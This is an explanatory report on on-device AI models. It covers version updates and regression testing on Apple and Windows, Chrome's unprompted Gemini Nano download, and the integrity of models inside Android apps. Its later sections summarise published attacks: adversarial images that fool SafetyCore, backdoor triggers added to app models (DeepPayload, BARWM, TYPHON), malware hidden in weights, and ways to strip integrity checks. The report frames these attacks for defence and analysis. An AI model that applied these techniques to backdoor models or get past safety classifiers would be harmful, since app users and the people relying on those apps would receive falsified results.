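Testing may also become harder because Microsoft is adding Windows features that run either on the device or in the cloud, as Bowden (2026) reports in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*. If one of these features gives a different answer, a tester would first need to establish whether it ran on the device or in the cloud.

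### Apple's model and version pinning

Developers who use AI models through a cloud service can often pin a version, so that their app keeps using it until they choose to switch. As of June 2026, Apple offered no such option for its on-device model, as an Apple engineer confirmed in *For Model Control & Metadata*, the company's question-and-answer thread for developers. The engineer advised developers to test their prompts with Apple's Evaluations framework and to rerun the tests as system updates change the model.

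The developer had also asked how often Apple changes the weights. The engineer replied that the model changes with operating-system updates but gave no schedule. A cautious developer would have to rerun the tests after every system update, including those that don't change the model.

A regression test compares new answers with old ones, but once a device has updated, the developer can no longer run the old model on it. The developer has to save the old answers beforehand, along with the version that produced them, or keep a spare device on the old system. The same applies to Phi Silica, which updates automatically. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* suggests no alternative, as its sample code loads whichever version is present without specifying one.

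Apple protects apps from one kind of regression, a change in output format. A developer can define the data that an app expects, such as an event with a title and a date, and the system forces the model's output into that structure. Apple (2025) describes this as a strong guarantee about format. After an update, the app should still receive a date in the right place, but the date could be wrong. Apps that read free text with their own code lack this protection, so a watermark can break them.

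### Why an adapter may stop working

Adapters are more fragile than prompts. Both companies let developers train them with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model's layers multiply their inputs by large matrices of weights. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and the app runs with their product added:

adapted weights = W + BA

Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. Apple's toolkit trains adapters of rank 32, so B would have 32 columns and A would have 32 rows. Together they would hold 131,072 weights, about 3% as many as W. Adapters this small take little compute to train and little space in an app.

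Training chooses B and A to correct the errors of one particular W. For example, if the base model gives a score of 1.3 where the task needs 1.0, training produces an adapter that subtracts 0.3. A later base model may give 1.0 on its own. The old adapter still subtracts 0.3, so the result falls to 0.7 and the app gets worse even though the base model has improved.

The adapter will not fit if the new model's matrices have a different shape, which seems likely for the move to Aion Instruct because that model is much smaller. That failure is easy to notice, but an adapter that loads and works less well could go undetected for months.

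Apple's 2025 documentation states that developers must retrain adapters for each new version of the base model. Apple recommends adapters only for advanced uses, after a developer has explored what the base model can do alone. Microsoft is less definite about its monthly updates. Its *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* tells developers to train on the latest version but does not state whether the resulting adapter will work with the next one. The sample code loads the adapter from a file and does not name the base version it needs.

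Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* advises developers who deploy the model to watch for regressions after operating-system updates, and to retrain or update their adapters if they find drift. Apple instead tells developers to assume that an update will make their adapters incompatible.

Microsoft estimates that a typical retraining job takes 45 to 60 minutes and recommends at least a few thousand examples. Checking the result is usually the larger task. For Learning Zone, an education app with an adapter that changes about 1% of Phi Silica's parameters, Microsoft (2025) worked with the quiz company Kahoot! on a scoring guide for human reviewers, because qualities such as engagement are hard to measure automatically. A small developer would struggle to repeat this work after every update. An app may also need several adapters at once, one for each base version its customers still use.

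### Counting negative flips

Developers and suppliers usually summarise a model's quality as accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, which hides negative flips. Take 100 test cases, of which the old model gets 80 right and the new one 85. Comparing them case by case might give this result:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
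| Old model wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The top row contains the six negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all test cases:

negative flip rate = 6 ÷ 100 = 6%

The 11 cases that went from wrong to right are positive flips, and the difference between the two gives the change in accuracy:

11 − 6 = 5 percentage points

Accuracy rises by 5 points even though 6% of cases get worse. Users who relied on the model for things it already did well see a slightly larger loss, because 6 of the 80 cases it used to get right (7.5%) now fail.

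The two accuracy figures alone only loosely limit the number of negative flips. With 80 right before and 85 after, there could be anywhere from 0 to 15, because the new model makes 15 errors and any of them could fall on cases the old model got right. If the two models' errors were unrelated, about 12 negative flips would be typical (80% of 15). A supplier that publishes only the two averages therefore leaves out the number of negative flips, which is what an existing user most needs to know.

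The test is also small. With six flips in 100 cases, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The gain in accuracy is uncertain too. The models differ on only 17 cases, and if they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur by chance about one time in three. If an update breaks 1% of cases, a tester needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

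Generated text is harder to score than answers to right-or-wrong questions. Two good summaries of the same article may have almost no sentences in common, so a tester needs a scoring guide or must check specific facts. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester can measure this variation by running the old model twice and counting the results that change. Only a higher count between the old and new models is good evidence that the update made a difference.

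An update can also cause problems by replacing one wrong answer with another. An app may contain a workaround for a known mistake, such as dates that always come out in American order. If the new model makes a different mistake, the workaround fails even though accuracy and the negative flip rate stay the same.

### What suppliers have measured

Apple researchers studied this problem in a 2024 paper, *MUSCLE*. Echterhoff and colleagues used the same procedure to train task adapters for old and new versions of several language models, but still found negative flips after the base model changed. Retraining an adapter, as Apple now requires, therefore does not by itself prevent regressions.

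They trained a further "compatibility adapter" for the new model to keep more of the old model's correct behaviour. It reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in a move from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. Even in the best case, most of the flips remained. Those models are now several generations old, so the work is better evidence that a supplier can measure and reduce flips before release than of how common flips are today.

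After compressing its on-device model to 2 bits per weight and training adapters to recover lost quality, Apple reported in 2025 that the model's score fell by about 4.6% on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, and rose by 1.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. These scores are averages, so even the MMLU gain may hide negative flips, which are questions the model answered correctly before the change but gets wrong after it.

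Apple also had human graders compare its model's answers with those of rival models of similar size. This helps someone choosing between models, but a developer whose app already uses Apple's model needs a comparison with the previous version. Apple appears to have the material for one. It collected 1,000 prompts in each supported language, so a 1% flip rate would show up as about ten flips per language. It also tests individual features, such as creating a calendar event from a photo of a flyer. An outside assessor could photograph a few hundred flyers and run the same test before and after each system update.

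Microsoft has released no evaluation metrics for Phi Silica, though its platform card describes internal checks for coherent answers, predictable formatting and stable speed. Al-Joundi promises a technical report on Aion Instruct. A case-by-case comparison with Phi Silica would probably be the most useful part for existing developers, if the report includes one.

### Pinning or forced updating

Developers benefit from pinning a model version because their tests stay valid. If a tax adviser's app passed 500 test cases, the results still hold next month only if the model is the same. Pinning also makes complaints easier to investigate, since the developer can rerun the prompt on the model that produced the bad answer, and it keeps adapters matched to their base model.

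Forced updating also has strong arguments in its favour. If a model has a known fault, such as a safety filter that a certain prompt can bypass, automatic replacement fixes it for people who would never install an update themselves. Apps that are no longer maintained would otherwise keep the faulty model indefinitely. The supplier also has fewer versions to support, and for Phi Silica each extra version means six more builds.

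Storage is sometimes given as a reason against pinning, but it is a weak one for a single older version. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, mostly compressed to 2 bits each:

3 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 0.75 GB

Some parts use more bits, so the true figure is a little higher. A modern phone could keep one previous version for a few months, much as AICore keeps one for three days. Letting every app choose any past version would take more storage, and two large models might have to share the phone's memory.

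A developer can already get full control by shipping a separate model inside the app. The developer then loses the advantages of a shared system model, including its optimisation for each chip, and becomes responsible for fixing any faults. This is realistic for a large company but less so for a developer who chose the built-in model because it was free and already on the device.

The case for forced updates is generally weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. An unpatched flaw in program code may let an attacker take over a PC, so delay is dangerous. A model that writes slightly weaker summaries poses no such threat, and changing it unexpectedly may do more harm than waiting a few months. Faults in safety filters, and model files that crash the program loading them, are more like security flaws and justify a quick replacement.

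A time-limited pin would let an app stay on the previous version for, say, 90 days after a new one arrives, while the supplier could still withdraw that version immediately for a serious fault. Developers would have time to run their tests and retrain adapters, and abandoned apps would still move to the new model eventually. The supplier would have to ship urgent fixes separately from changes in quality, and label them honestly. Microsoft's monthly notes do not currently make that distinction, so administrators who were allowed to delay Phi Silica updates would have no basis for deciding which ones could wait.

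## SafetyCore and Gemini Nano in Chrome: models installed without a prompt

Many users of Google's Chrome browser learned only in May 2026 that Chrome had downloaded an AI model to their computers in the background without asking. The model was a desktop version of Gemini Nano, with a weights file of about 4 GB.

The dispute was about permission, and nobody claimed that the file was fake or altered. Permission matters when a model is first installed and again when an update changes what the features built on it may read, keep or send. The same questions about permission apply to Android's SafetyCore and AICore services on phones.

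### How the file reached users' computers

The dispute began on 4 May, when the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on That Privacy Guy. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated audit of 100 websites. A script loaded the pages with no keyboard or mouse input. The next afternoon, Chrome created a folder called OptGuideOnDeviceModel and, 14 minutes and 28 seconds later, moved the finished weights file into it. Hanff took these times from a log of file changes that macOS keeps independently of Chrome, so they are good evidence for that one machine.

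Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that a reporter found the file on one Mac, but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. When the reporter deleted the file's folder from the first Mac, the file returned several minutes later.

Some of the variation comes from Chrome's requirements. According to Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026), a computer needs at least 22 GB of free space, an unmetered connection, and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or a main processor with four cores and 16 GB of RAM. In August, Android Authority reported that Google's help page now listed a requirement of about 20 GB of free space, although the model still took up about 4 GB. Chrome removes the model if space later runs short, and the blogger Vivian Voss puts that threshold at 10 GB.

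According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the download usually starts with the first request to create an AI tool, such as a summariser, and a web page can make that request. On a new profile, a page can also start the download just by checking whether such a tool is available, if Chrome's AI scam detection is active. Hanff's script visited many sites on a new profile, so one of them may have started the download. He points instead to a feature flag in that profile, OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, whose name suggests that Chrome would have fetched the model anyway. Either way, a user can receive the model without choosing to use an AI feature.

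Deleting the model file does not stop Chrome from downloading it again. In the reported cases, Chrome replaced the file within minutes or after a restart. When Chrome itself removes the model to free up space, it waits for a new request before downloading it again, according to Google's page. The page does not cover deletion by the user.

Google told reporters that in February it began rolling out a Chrome setting that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates. TechRadar reported the setting in Canary, Chrome's early test version. In May, 9to5Google (2026) found it on a Windows machine with Chrome 147 but not on a MacBook with the same version. Engadget pointed out that Hanff's post overlooked the setting. But Hanff found that the flag for background downloads controls whether the on-device AI settings appear. If he is right, Chrome can start downloading the model before the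 user has had a chance to refuse it.

### The legal argument

Hanff bases his main argument on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. He also claims breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to be open about their use of personal data and, by default, to use no more of it than they need.

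The ePrivacy argument is stronger than the GDPR claims because the ePrivacy rule, as Hanff describes it, covers any stored information, including a weights file that contains nothing about the user. The GDPR claims depend on Chrome handling personal data, which Hanff says it does when it measures the computer's hardware and when a feature runs the model on a user's text.

In its statement, Google described Gemini Nano as a lightweight model, offered in Chrome since 2024, that powers "important security capabilities like scam detection" without sending the user's data to the cloud. Security is a good reason to want the model, but the download may not be strictly necessary, since Chrome works without the file and deletes it when the disk fills up. TechRadar also noted that the benefit of AI scam detection over the ordinary version was unclear.

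Android Authority suggested that users probably gave permission when they installed Chrome and agreed to let it download the files it needs. That reasonably describes how people treat software updates, but such a general agreement probably doesn't amount to specific consent for an AI model. However, Hanff's reading of the law could also cover many ordinary updates, which store files that nobody explicitly requested, so a regulator would have to explain how installing a model differs.

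Parisa Tabriz, who heads Chrome, told the press that users could opt out. Hanff replied in a later post on That Privacy Guy that the law requires an opt-in. These are one critic's legal arguments, and he mentions no formal complaint to a regulator in his original post.

### How Chrome checks a model package

Chrome delivers the model as a component, a part of the browser that it can update without a new browser release. Most of Chrome's code comes from Chromium, an open-source project. According to Chromium's *Component Updater*, each component arrives as a CRX file, a signed ZIP archive. Chrome identifies the component by a hash of the supplier's public key.

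The signature covers the entire archive and part of its header, according to *crx3.proto*, which defines the format. Hanff found that Google's updater had fetched a 7 MB control file for the model over plain HTTP. This need not be alarming, because altering the download would break the signature.

After the signature check, Chrome unpacks the archive. The installer reads the version number from the package's manifest, moves the files into a folder named after that version and runs a function called VerifyInstallation. According to Chromium's installer code, Chrome runs it again when it registers its components, at or close to browser startup.

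Each component supplies its own VerifyInstallation, so the second check could hash every file or merely confirm that the files exist. The general installer code does not check the package signature again at this point. The signature covers the packed archive, so Chrome would need a separate list of hashes to check the unpacked weights. Hanff's log shows a file called verified_contents.json arriving with the weights, and its name suggests such a list. Google does not explain on its model management page whether Chrome compares the weights with this file, either at startup or each time it loads the model. The page also provides no hashes for an outsider to compare.

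This gap matters more in Chrome than in the sealed parts of an iPhone. On a Mac, the weights file belongs to the user's account, so another program running under that account could probably overwrite it without root access, much as researchers have altered models inside Android apps. An attacker who can do this can usually steal the user's documents too, which limits the extra harm. But a scammer could still benefit from damaging a scam detector, because the user would continue to trust it.

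After downloading the model, Chrome runs test prompts and checks that each answer contains an expected piece of text. The Apple and Microsoft documentation described earlier does not mention such a check. The prompts and expected text are stored in the package's configuration file, in a section that Chromium's definition of the file describes as being for "validating the model and device after download". Hanff's profile recorded one attempt at this validation. The check should catch a model that produces nonsense on a particular graphics processor, but a model with a backdoor or many negative flips could easily pass.

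### Updates and old versions

Chrome checks for a new Gemini Nano model when the browser starts and for new adapters every day. It keeps using the current model while it downloads the next one, then switches without a restart, though a prompt running at that moment may fail. Every base model update is a complete download because, according to Google, the weights can differ so much between versions that calculating and applying a patch would be slow. Each new base model also requires new adapters, for the reason explained for Phi Silica.

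When Chrome registers a component, its general installer selects one version and deletes the other version folders. If Gemini Nano follows this procedure, as its folder layout suggests, a user who gets a worse model cannot switch back, and Google would have to send the old one again as another 4 GB download. AICore keeps the old and new models together for three days, which leaves some time to revert.

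Google may be able to send an older version on purpose. In Chrome 105, Chromium's installer rejected any package with a lower version number than the installed one. The same function in version 141 lacks that check and has a comment about supporting downgrades. The change makes it easier to undo a bad release, but this part of the installer no longer stops rollback attacks. Protection therefore depends on the rest of the update system, including the server that chooses which version to send.

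An outsider can find the installed model's version only by manually opening an internal Chrome page, chrome://on-device-internals. A website that uses the model cannot read the version, so its developer cannot record which model gave a bad answer. The browser's version does not identify the model either, because Chrome chooses a larger or smaller variant of Gemini Nano based on the graphics processor's speed. Anyone complaining about an answer would need a screenshot of the internal page, taken before the next update.

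It is also hard to tell from a version number whether a model is up to date. Hanff's new profile received version 2025.8.8.1141 in April 2026. If the number is a date, the build was more than eight months old. It may still have been the newest one for his hardware, but he had no way to check without a public list of releases.

### SafetyCore and attacks that leave the file alone

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 as an Android system service that other apps can use to detect sensitive images, such as those containing nudity. Google Messages blurs a flagged picture and shows a warning. The model runs on the phone, so the picture does not have to go to a server for classification.

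*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) examined the service on a Pixel 6. That phone went on sale in 2021, so SafetyCore must have been installed later. It was presumably installed in the background without a prompt to the owner, as most of Google's system components are. The service has a package name and version number separate from Android's, which suggests that Google can update it without a full system release.

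It is less clear how SafetyCore receives model updates. Guyomard and colleagues found the model among the service's downloaded files. If the service fetches the model separately, the service's version number may not identify the model, and an auditor would need a hash of the model file. There appears to be no public list of SafetyCore models to compare that hash with.

Guyomard and colleagues showed that an outsider could extract the model and use it to craft images that the model misjudges. They did not alter the installed file.

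A file check cannot prevent this because the attacker changes the picture, not the model. Every hash and signature on the recipient's phone remains correct, but the genuine model gives the wrong answer. Without access to that phone, the attacker can study a copy of the model on their own device and send the altered picture as an ordinary message, just as a scammer can reword a text to get past Apple's message filter. Encrypting the model would slow the attacker down, but the phone has to decrypt it to run it, and an attacker with full control of their own phone can capture it then.

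A replacement model can fix some of this. If SafetyCore regularly misjudged one kind of picture, Google could train a new version on more examples and send it out. The new version may also stop being fooled by pictures that an attacker had tuned to the old one. But the attacker can then extract the new model and tune pictures to it, and a copy from one phone should be enough to target every phone with the same version.

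Training on known attack pictures one at a time doesn't work well, because the model can still misclassify small variations of the same picture. Training on large numbers of them helps more, but Guyomard and colleagues note that it often makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. For SafetyCore, that could mean putting more harmless photos behind a warning. Frequent updates therefore make attacks harder but don't stop them, and the app should not present the blur as a guarantee.

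### How AICore separates Gemini Nano from apps

Apps have much less access to a model provided through AICore than to one they bundle as a file. The weights are outside the app's storage, so the app cannot replace them. According to Google's developer documentation, AICore isolates each request. As described earlier, it also keeps no record of inputs or outputs and leaves model downloads to Private Compute Services.

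These measures protect the model and limit what AICore can leak, but they do not control what an app collects before sending a request or what it does with the answer. Even if AICore works exactly as Google describes, a note-taking app could copy a user's messages into a prompt, receive a summary and upload that summary to its own server.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) scores AICore from 0 (no control) to 3 (a tested control), based on its public documentation. It gives AICore 1 for limiting access to data, 1 for keeping contexts apart and 2 for its rule against keeping requests. It gives no score for notice to users or for accountability when the system changes, because the documents did not settle either point. Chung and Badhe both work at Google. They used only public sources and did not test AICore, so the scores reflect its documented design rather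 than its measured behaviour.

### When an update widens what a system may do

Chung and Badhe argue more broadly that local processing determines only where the computation happens, not which data the system gathers, how long it keeps them or what it may do with the result. An update can change any of these while every calculation stays on the device, which they call governance drift.

Their worked example is an assistant that prepares a user for a meeting. It is allowed to read one calendar entry, a folder of documents and selected work emails, and to draft a follow-up message. Suppose an update also lets it search personal email, or send the message without asking. The user may already have granted access to email, so the operating system would not ask for a new permission. A medical appointment from a personal email could end up in a message to colleagues, even though the model runs on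 the phone.

A hash of the weights would detect few such changes. For example, Chrome's configuration file controls how each feature builds the model's input, so Google could change how the input is built without changing the weights.

| What the update changes | Does the hash of the weights change? | How an auditor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same features | Yes | Compare hashes, then rerun old tests |
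| The instructions that build the model's input | No | Compare configuration files |
| A feature that the supplier switches on remotely | No | Compare feature settings on the device |
| What an app does with the answer | No | Watch a test account with planted data |

Chung and Badhe cite Microsoft's 2024 redesign of Recall, a Windows feature that takes searchable snapshots of the screen, as an example of such changes. Microsoft changed whether users had to opt in, how Windows isolated the data and who could access it. These changes followed criticism and mostly tightened the controls, but an assessment of the earlier design would still have been out of date.

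Chrome's settings page used to say that its AI models run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Google dropped those words in May 2026, according to Hanff's post on That Privacy Guy. Hanff suggests that either the old claim was false, Google was changing the system, or its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the promise. A milder possibility is that the model runs locally but a feature built on it sends some result to a server, which would make the old sentence too broad. Hanff offers no evidence that data left the device, and Google was still telling reporters that week that it did not. The edit is a good reason to ask Google for an explanation, but it is weak evidence that the software changed.

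Chung and Badhe propose detecting drift by comparing successive releases under the same conditions. An auditor runs the same tasks on the old and new builds, lists every new destination for data, and checks whether the user received a notice and whether someone reviewed the change. The auditor must record missing observations as missing, not as safe, because a device that reported nothing may have behaved unsafely. Chung and Badhe collected no data from real devices, so the method's cost and accuracy are unknown.

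An outside tester can do part of this without the supplier's help. The tester plants a distinctive phrase in a personal email that the assistant should not read, runs the meeting task several times and looks for the phrase in the output. After each update, the tester repeats the runs. A single appearance proves a leak, but a clean result proves less. Suppose the assistant leaks the phrase in 22% of runs. The chance of seeing no leak in twelve runs would still be:

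0.78¹² ≈ 5%

Twelve clean runs therefore can't rule out a leak in about a fifth of cases. Chung and Badhe would treat such a result as inconclusive, partly because the tester may not know every route by which the assistant could have reached the email.

### The case for silent updates

Asking users about every update would also do harm. Chrome's component system starts checking for updates six minutes after the browser opens and can deliver them without a new browser release. In Hanff's log, the model arrived in the same few minutes as an update to the list of website certificates Chrome should no longer trust. A prompt about that list would benefit nobody, because people who ignored it would remain exposed to sites already known to be unsafe. Hanff's objection is that Chrome treated the model and the list as equivalent.

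The case for automatically replacing faulty safety filters also applies to scam detectors. Scammers change their methods, so a detector that can't be updated without the user's permission will soon be out of date. Users who see frequent permission prompts also learn to click "Allow" without reading, which makes the important prompts less effective.

However, the need for fast repair is a stronger reason to update a model the user already has than to install 4 GB of weights on the computer of someone who has never used an AI feature. Chrome could ask once, when a feature first needs the model, and then repair it silently. Hanff proposes something close to this. But scam detection would then start later, or never for users who decline.

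### Notice, version records and refusal

A workable rule would require a notice when the model first arrives and whenever an update expands what its features may read, keep, send or do. The first notice should give the download size and list the features that use the model. A later notice might read, "Meeting summaries can now use your personal email." Routine changes to the weights would not need a pop-up, but they should appear in a public record.

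Chrome's internal page shows only the installed version. A more useful record would list past versions, their installation dates, and the hashes of their weights, adapters and configuration files. The supplier would publish the same hashes with a short description of each change. A user could then check whether a model changed on the day an app started to malfunction, and an auditor could confirm that two people had the same model. This would take the supplier little work, since its build system must already have these details.

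A way to refuse a model or its updates is harder to design. Chrome's switch removes the model and stops its updates, but features such as scam detection may stop working too. The EU Cyber Resilience Act will require an opt-out from automatic security updates. Neither helps users who want the latest fixes but don't want an assistant to read more of their email. Suppliers would have to ship new capabilities separately from fixes and leave them off until the user agrees. Supporting both users who accept and users who decline would require extra testing, but a permission switch needs far less upkeep than a second version of the model.

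## Models inside Android apps: alteration after release and the defences

Many Android apps include their own AI models instead of calling a shared one such as Gemini Nano. A payment app may use one to match faces, and a camera app may use one to find the sky in a photo. No system service like AICore manages these models, so each app's developer decides how to store, check and replace them.

Researchers have shown since 2021 that they can alter the models inside many Android apps without breaking the apps. To harm someone else this way, an attacker usually has to get that person to install a rebuilt copy of the app, which could do worse things than run an altered model. A model downloaded after installation is probably the more realistic weak point, because Android's check on the app does not cover it.

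### What the app's signature covers

A model shipped with an app is inside the APK, the signed package that Android installs. Before installation, Android verifies the signature over the package's contents, including the model. Changing one weight invalidates the signature, so an attacker has to re-sign the altered package with a different key. Android then refuses to install it as an update to the genuine app because the keys do not match.

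The app's signature does not cover a model that the app downloads later. Suppose a plant-identification app downloads a new model every month. Android checked the app before the first download and has no record of what the later files should contain. Each model arrives as ordinary data, and only the developer's own code can check it. An encrypted connection protects the file on its way to the phone, but it does not help if an intruder has altered the file on the download server.

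The developer can close this gap by putting a public key in the app and signing each model with the matching secret key. The app checks the signature each time it loads a model and rejects any version older than the last one it accepted. Storing the model's hash in the app is simpler, but every new model would need an app update.

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to tamper with a model without rebuilding the app. An attacker could intercept a download, or use a malicious app to overwrite a model kept in storage that other apps can access. The paper tests neither, because both are hard to study across many apps. Its success rate therefore covers only models inside the package, where Android's signature gives the most protection.

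### How an altered model keeps the app working

An app typically sends its model a picture and receives a list of labels with scores. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* that the app does not monitor the steps in between. A replacement model that takes the same kind of input and returns the same kind of output will usually run.

The DeepPayload attack adds a small second network beside the original one. It looks for a trigger, such as a particular sticker, and sets a value m to 1 if it finds the trigger and 0 if it does not. The altered model then returns:

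answer = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer

In an app that reads banknotes aloud for blind people, m is 0 for an ordinary 20-euro note, so the original answer stays unchanged. If someone has marked the note with the trigger, m is 1 and the original answer is discarded. Li and colleagues made a real app of this kind identify a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the change. In five standard image models, the added network lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points on 2,000 pictures. It added less than 2 milliseconds to each answer. A developer could detect the alteration immediately by comparing hashes, but a user who has only the altered app has no original to compare it with.

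### What the experiments altered

The early work was on model theft. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun and colleagues analysed 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores. They found that 41% of the apps with models left them unprotected, and that even encrypted models were easy to recover. As with Apple's readable weights, access to the model makes an alteration easier to plan.

Li and colleagues then tried altering the models in real apps. They collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common Google formats. An automated tool added the trigger network to each model and rebuilt the app. Of the rebuilt apps, 54 (47%) ran normally, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads.

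"Success" here means that the app accepted the altered model and did not crash. Li and colleagues describe changed results in only three apps: the banknote reader, a face-login app that mistook one person for another, and a traffic-sign app that reported a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". Their headline success rate of 93.5% for the trigger is somewhat generous, because it is the overall accuracy for the best of three triggers, an alert icon, in photos taken by 30 users. The detector found 89% of the icons, 73% of the face masks and 58% of the hand-written signs.

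In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a malicious program in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it barely affects the model's answers. One 4.73 MB model held a 2.09 MB program and lost 0.4% in accuracy. The method worked in 24 of 58 Google Play apps, and VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, flagged none of the rebuilt apps.

Weights cannot run by themselves, however, so the attacker also has to change the app's model-running software to extract the program and start it. A scanner could look for that change in the code without interpreting the weights. The method relies on the spare precision of 32-bit weights, so models compressed to 8 bits or fewer per weight leave much less room for the program.

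Models on phones usually come in a format that lets them produce answers but does not support further training. This is a weak barrier, since the tool in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) automatically converted 92.6% of 244 such models back into a form that supports the calculations used in training.

Wei and colleagues used a similar conversion in their attack, BARWM. DeepPayload's extra network is visible to anyone who inspects the model's structure, so they changed only the weights. They retrained a copy of the model to respond to a nearly invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture, then converted it back. They extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and understood 11 well enough to use as targets, including models that identify traffic signs, banknotes and pneumonia.

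In Wei and colleagues' tests on MobileNetV2, a standard model for phones, the hidden pattern worked 93% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 68.1% to 61.3%. A developer who tested the altered model might well notice a loss that large. They ran the experiments on a server, so they did not measure how the altered models behave on a phone.

Wei and colleagues report that BARWM beat DeepPayload by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the real-world models. That comparison is doubtful because two standard models lost more than 35 points of accuracy in their rerun of DeepPayload, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a loss of 0.9 points for each. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to the added network. This explanation fits poorly with the design, since the added network runs beside the original and does not change its weights. It seems more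 likely that the rerun differed in how it trained the trigger detector or prepared pictures for it.

TYPHON, the weight-rewriting backdoor attack, dates from 2026 and needs no retraining. Huang and colleagues describe it as the first practical attack of its type on phone models and report that it can also make a model perform worse overall. Their survey gives no sample size or success rate, and its first author also led the work on TYPHON. The hard part is finding the few weights that matter in a large model and changing them without spoiling its normal answers. The Core ML experiment avoided most of this difficulty because one of its models had only 208 bytes of weights.

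### Repackaged apps and the attacker's own phone

In these experiments, the researchers worked on copies they controlled. Getting a rebuilt app onto other people's devices is harder because Android rejects it as an update. Anyone who already has the genuine app would have to remove it first or install the rebuilt copy under another name, perhaps from an unofficial store.

With some apps, however, users can harm someone else by altering their own copy, because the app checks them on another person's behalf. The apps that Li and colleagues altered include a parental-control app, an attendance checker and a medical app that confirms that a patient has taken a medicine. A child, employee or patient may have a reason to deceive the app and already has the phone, so they don't need to trick anyone into installing an altered copy. The parent, employer or clinic then relies on the false result.

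An attacker with root access to someone else's phone can replace the model directly but, as with Apple's widget model, would usually gain more by spying on the owner. Changing a face-matching or fraud-detection model could still help an attacker who wants the victim to keep trusting the app.

### What each defence stops

Encryption and obfuscation mainly keep the model secret, while the other defences can also protect it against alteration. Huang and colleagues collected the overheads in the table from tests of individual tools.

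| Defence | Attacker it can stop | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | Someone who only unpacks the app | Storing a key safely; decrypting at startup | The decrypted model is in memory while it runs |
| Obfuscation, which disguises the model's structure and weights | Someone using standard tools to read models | About 20% more memory and 3 to 60 MB of extra app size for one tool | An attacker can watch the model run |
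| Signature or hash check at load time | Someone who can replace the model but not the app's code | Startup 50 to 69% longer for one tool, or 449 milliseconds on average | Someone who rebuilds the app can remove the check |
| Hardware-isolated execution | Someone who controls the main operating system | First word of an answer 5 to 28% later for one language-model system | Few apps can use it easily |
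| Remote check of the app and device | Someone who needs a server to accept an altered app | A server and a network connection | Offline features keep working |

Encryption can make a targeted change harder because the attacker first has to recover the model, but it does not by itself prevent a replacement. If the key is inside the app, an attacker can extract it and use it to encrypt an altered model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* reports that some developers reuse one encrypted model in several apps, so breaking the protection in one app exposes the others.

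Obfuscation can slow an attacker down. DynaMO, a tool that disguises a model's operations by linking them in pairs, reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.8% to 52.5%, but increased memory use by 28%. The phone must still perform the original calculation to give the right answer, so the information an attacker needs must appear while the model runs.

Hardware isolation runs the model, or part of it, in an area of the processor that the main operating system cannot read or change. Because this area has little memory, many designs keep only the most sensitive part of the model there. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, ArrowMatch, that recovered private weights from some of these designs by comparing the part left outside with a public model.

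Most of these designs aim to keep a model secret. To protect its integrity as well, the isolated area would have to verify the supplier's signature before running the model. *THEMIS*, a 2025 paper on marking models to prove ownership, describes adoption of hardware isolation in mobile products as limited. App developers would need it to work with many model formats and chips, and no widely used software yet handles this.

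### Why an attacker can remove a check inside the app

If an app stores the hash of its model and will not start when the file does not match, an attacker who rebuilds the app can replace the stored hash with that of the altered model or delete the comparison. Altering the model already requires the attacker to sign the whole package again, so changing the check adds no further obstacle. Moving the check elsewhere in the app makes it harder to find, but the attacker can still change it.

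MMGuard, a 2021 defence, goes further by making the model depend on the app. It scrambles the weights and recovers them with a key derived partly from the developer's signature. A model copied into another app gives useless answers, and an altered model fails a hash check at startup. MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps. But the code that derives the key and compares the hashes still runs inside the app, and Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can study and change it there.

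Such checks do stop some attacks in practice. Li and colleagues failed on 62 of their 116 apps, and 34 of those failures came from defences against rebuilding, such as a check on the app's signature while it runs. The other 28 came from limits in their own tool, such as unfamiliar file formats. A better tool might have reached:

54 + 28 = 82 of 116 apps, or 71%

An attacker working on one app by hand could probably get past some of the 34 as well, but even a simple check is a real obstacle to altering hundreds of apps automatically.

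A check on the model file also misses changes to the code around it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an experiment that changed how apps prepare pictures for the model, for example by resizing or rotating them. It succeeded in about 82% of 320 apps and left the models untouched, so every model hash would still have matched.

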